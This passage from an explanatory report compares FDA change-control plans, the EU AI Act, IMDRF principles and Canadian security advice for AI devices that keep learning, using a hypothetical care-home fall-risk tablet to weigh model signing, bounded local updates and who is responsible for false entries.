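2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and sets the pass marks.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of all the changes together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care alarm whose maker plans to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (recall) within a set margin of the original's. If a retrained version meets both conditions, the maker can release it to hospitals without a new submission. Another retrained version can predict trouble before it starts. The maker would need a new submission to market the alarm for that purpose, because the plan included no way to test its predictions.

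The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the latest one. This helps prevent the long series of small losses that Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated. If a version fails, the maker can repeat the test only after tracing the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. Otherwise, the maker must record the failure and not install the update. A maker who follows this rule cannot keep retraining from new random starting points until one version passes by luck.

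An appendix lists questions for makers to consider, including how they will stop anyone from adding or deleting data to change the model's behaviour, how they will avoid tuning the model to a test set they use repeatedly, and when they will roll back an update. The 2024 text does not mention feedback loops.

In another invented example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings follows its retraining plan, except that it has to use a different standard for the correct answers. That change alone means the maker needs a new submission. Selling a device after such a departure from the plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the device or ask a court to stop sales.

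The hypothetical care-home tablet might not need a plan. US law defines a medical device as a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body, but excludes some administrative software. A tablet that counts incidents to help a manager schedule shifts probably falls outside this definition. A version that used diagnoses and medicines to estimate a named resident's risk of falling would be much closer to a medical device.

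If the FDA did treat the tablet as a device, its maker would struggle to set the pass marks. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the international device regulators' forum IMDRF, recommends numerical criteria that are statistically sound and clinically meaningful. Detecting a drop in recall from 90% to 80% takes about 70 incidents, but the home has logged only four. The maker could test on cases from many other homes, which would fit the FDA's preference for test data from sites that did not supply the training data, but those cases cannot show whether the tablet has adapted correctly to this home.

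### Automatic and local changes

The FDA distinguishes changes that software installs by itself, which it also calls continuous learning, from changes that require a person to act or decide. It is willing to consider plans for automatic changes, but regards them as more complex and weighs each device's benefits and risks. It suggests that makers set clear limits on what automatic updates can change.

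The maker must also state whether a change will be the same on every device or differ between sites or patients. If the change is local, the plan should explain which local conditions justify it. For example, the tablet's maker might cite a large change in the home's residents, and would have to say how often the tablet updates.

The ventilator example includes a local change that follows the plan. The maker retrains the model for patients with a particular condition, checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes, and installs the update only at the sites where it applies. None of the guidance's six worked examples involves a device that retrains itself.

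IMDRF makes the same distinctions. For local changes, it suggests that the plan describe how the maker will monitor and check each site's version and work with the local health institution. These are principles for regulators to adapt, and some countries may not accept such plans.

Few makers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. A device would need a plan to lawfully learn in ways that could significantly affect safety, so at most 43 of these devices could do so.

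There may be no authorised devices that keep learning in use. When the FDA published its guidance in December 2024, the news site Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the market as "locked", meaning that they did not change in use. No public record appears to identify an authorised device that has kept learning since then. But the records are too incomplete to rule one out, because the public descriptions of about 12 of the 43 plans lacked at least one of four recommended elements.

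The FDA is still developing its rules. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists final guidance on change plans for medical devices in general among the agency's priorities for 2026. The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives was still a draft in April, according to Maynard Nexsen's *The AI in SaMD Trifecta* (2026). In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after they go on sale.

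### The European Union's AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern systems it classes as high-risk. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) summarises the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which range from risk management and record-keeping to human oversight and cybersecurity. These requirements apply mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, rather than to the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

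Under Article 15, the provider of a system that continues to learn must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take measures against any feedback loops that remain. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

The tablet's provider would therefore have to deal with an alert that makes staff record more incidents in one corridor than in an equally dangerous one. Logging which alerts were on would be a sensible first step. It is less clear whether the article covers a correct warning that prevents a fall, since neither the warning nor the resulting record is biased in the ordinary sense. Yet retraining on such records can switch off a useful warning, as in the example of the 100 flagged patients. Under-reporting comes under the Act's more general duties on data quality and accuracy,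 since it is not an attack either.

Article 43(4) closely resembles the FDA's change plan. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, and normally needs another after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning, changes to it and its performance don't count as substantial modifications when the provider specified them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The tablet's provider might document that local learning can at most double an estimated risk and that recall will stay above 80%. If recall then fell to 60%, the exemption would no longer cover the change, but a home with few audited incidents might not detect the drop.

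Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The tablet's stop button should pause retraining as well as hide the warnings, because otherwise false entries would continue to change the model.

None of these duties applies yet. Amendments to the Act came into force in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems.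 Article 43 is in a later section, but the assessment it requires is against the postponed requirements, so it should have little practical effect until those requirements apply.

The date for the tablet depends on its purpose. If it were a medical device that needed an outside assessment under EU law, the later date would apply. Otherwise, it would be high-risk only if it fell within one of the Act's stand-alone categories, which cover fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. Forecasting incidents on a shift does not clearly fit any of them, so the tablet might not be high-risk. If the home also used it to evaluate individual carers, it could fall under the employment category, and the duties would start in December 2027.

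### A signature that breaks at the first update

Security advice applies whether or not the tablet is a medical device. In its July 2026 guidance, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends that edge devices run only approved, signed models and check the signature before loading them.

To sign a model, the maker calculates a hash of the file and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The device calculates the hash again and checks it against the signature with the matching public key. This works well for updates from the maker, who can sign every new version, but a model that retrains on the tablet no longer matches its signature after the first update.

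Switching off the check would let anyone with access to the tablet replace the model. The tablet could sign its own updates, but the signature would show only which device produced the model, not that anyone had approved it. The guidance also advises small organisations to set an alert for any change in a model's hash. A tablet that retrained every night would set off this alert each time, and staff would soon ignore it.

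### Signing the training procedure

The maker could sign the training program, its settings, the starting model and the validation gate instead of each finished model. The tablet would run only that program and record the hash of each new model and of the entries used to train it. An inspector could rerun the program on the same entries and check that the resulting model matched the recorded hash.

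For a tablet that divides incidents by shifts, this check is exact and takes moments. A neural network may end up with slightly different weights on different hardware, so the maker would have to keep the random choices and the details of the arithmetic the same.

The check would detect a swapped model file but not false reports. If ten shifts were falsely reported as quiet, the approved program would run as designed but calculate the wrong rate.

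### Limiting what can change

Another option is to keep the signed model frozen and let the tablet adjust only a few numbers within signed limits. When the FDA asks which parts of the software can change, it mentions a small set of coefficients as one possibility. The phones that fine-tuned language models overnight also kept the original weights frozen. But even small add-on matrices can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so the limits have to apply to the model's outputs as well as to the number of weights the tablet can change.

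Suppose the signed model gives a risk for each kind of shift, and the tablet learns a single multiplier for the whole home. The maker keeps the multiplier between 0.85 and 2, and the tablet warns when the adjusted risk is above 8%.

| Shift | Signed estimate | Possible range after local learning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 10% | 8.5% to 20% | Always on |
| Night | 6% | 5.1% to 12% | Depends on local reports |
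| Morning | 3% | 2.6% to 6% | Always off |

False reports of quiet shifts can't switch off the evening warning, no matter how many there are. For the same reason, the warning will stay on even if evenings become much safer. If the true morning risk rises to 12%, the tablet can't warn about it until the maker approves new limits.

The limits must be measured from the signed model rather than the previous update, or a series of small permitted updates could still switch off the evening warning.

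This seems the best option for a small home because, like recalibration, it needs little data. Learning from under-reported incidents could still lower each estimate, but by at most 15%.

### Approving each version

The tablet could also train a candidate model and wait for the maker to sign it. This would comply with the Canadian advice and count as a manual change under the FDA's guidance. But if 500 homes each produced a new version every week, the maker would have to approve 26,000 a year. At 15 minutes each, that is 6,500 hours, or about four people working full time. An offline tablet would also have to keep its old model until it reconnected.

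A server could test and sign the versions automatically, but its signature would mean only that a version had passed the tests. Each home provides so few incidents to test on that the server would sign most of the bad versions too.

### Who is responsible for the home's own entries

The FDA expects the maker to control who can alter the training data and to monitor the device's safety as it changes. Even if the maker followed the plan exactly, a carer's false entries could make the model worse and leave a less safe device on the market. The maker would not need to file a new submission for changes that followed the plan, but it would still have to monitor the device and respond to the problem.

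Under the AI Act, the provider must design a system that can cope with foreseeable errors and attacks. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and ensure that the input data it controls are suitable. A home that changed the system substantially, for example by removing the limits on local learning, could take on the provider's duties. According to Punzi and colleagues, the tablet's provider would still be responsible for the finished high-risk system if the tablet used another company's language model to read free-text reports.

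The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security addresses the organisation that uses the device. It warns that edge AI gives this organisation more responsibility for security and safety, although its advice is not law. It also suggests answering four questions about one real device. A manager's answers for the tablet might be:

- **What does it decide by itself?** Whether to show a warning, and when to replace its own model.
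- **Which inputs affect those decisions?** Staff reports, and shifts for which nobody filed a report.
- **What happens if it fails?** The home may schedule too few carers on a dangerous evening.
- **What is the fallback?** A minimum staffing level that does not depend on the tablet.

The home cannot leave everything to the maker, because only its staff can report most incidents. But the maker decides how the software treats a missing report. A fair division of the work would depend on how the reports change the model.

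| What changed the model | What the home can control | What the maker can control |
|---|---|---|
| Staff left out falls | Training staff and checking care notes | Whether the tablet treats a missing report as a quiet shift |
| Someone used a shared login to add false quiet shifts | Giving each carer a separate login | How far new entries can lower an estimate |
| Warnings changed which incidents staff recorded | Checking some shifts without a warning | Recording which warnings were on and allowing for them in training |

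None of these three sets of rules determines who would compensate an injured resident. That would depend on other laws, the contract and what each side could prove. Without a record of the entries used to train each version, neither side could show whether the harm came from the home's reports or the maker's software. The Canadian guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs of both the system's actions and people's interventions.

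### The case for freezing the model, and the case against

When all homes share one model, the maker can learn from its mistakes in every home. If 500 homes each have four incidents, the maker has 2,000 incidents for testing that model, enough to measure its recall to within about 1.3 percentage points. If each tablet retrains itself, the maker has 500 different models and only four incidents to test each one. When one tablet fails, the maker also can't tell whether the other 499 have the same fault.

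But a frozen model can become unsafe as its surroundings change. Suppose a home's tablet has recorded 6 incidents in 100 evenings, so it estimates the risk at 6% and its warning is off. New residents then double the true risk to 12%. A frozen tablet never warns, while one that retrains on its whole log starts to warn after a little over 50 more evenings. Dabek and colleagues also suggest that the rare use of change plans may be a missed opportunity to improve devices.

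Retraining helps here only if staff report most incidents. If they had recorded half of them throughout, the recorded rate would have risen from 3% to 6%, and neither tablet would ever have given a warning. In that home, better reporting would improve safety more than retraining the model.

Even if the model on the tablet is frozen, the maker can retrain it centrally on reports from many homes, test it and send out a signed update, provided the homes can share the necessary data. Some models last for years, as Scotland's score for emergency admissions did, so the maker needn't issue updates on a fixed schedule. The FDA suggests that plans name the events that trigger retraining, such as a change in the data. A care home could use a trigger that does not depend on incident reports, such as a third of its residents being new since the last test.
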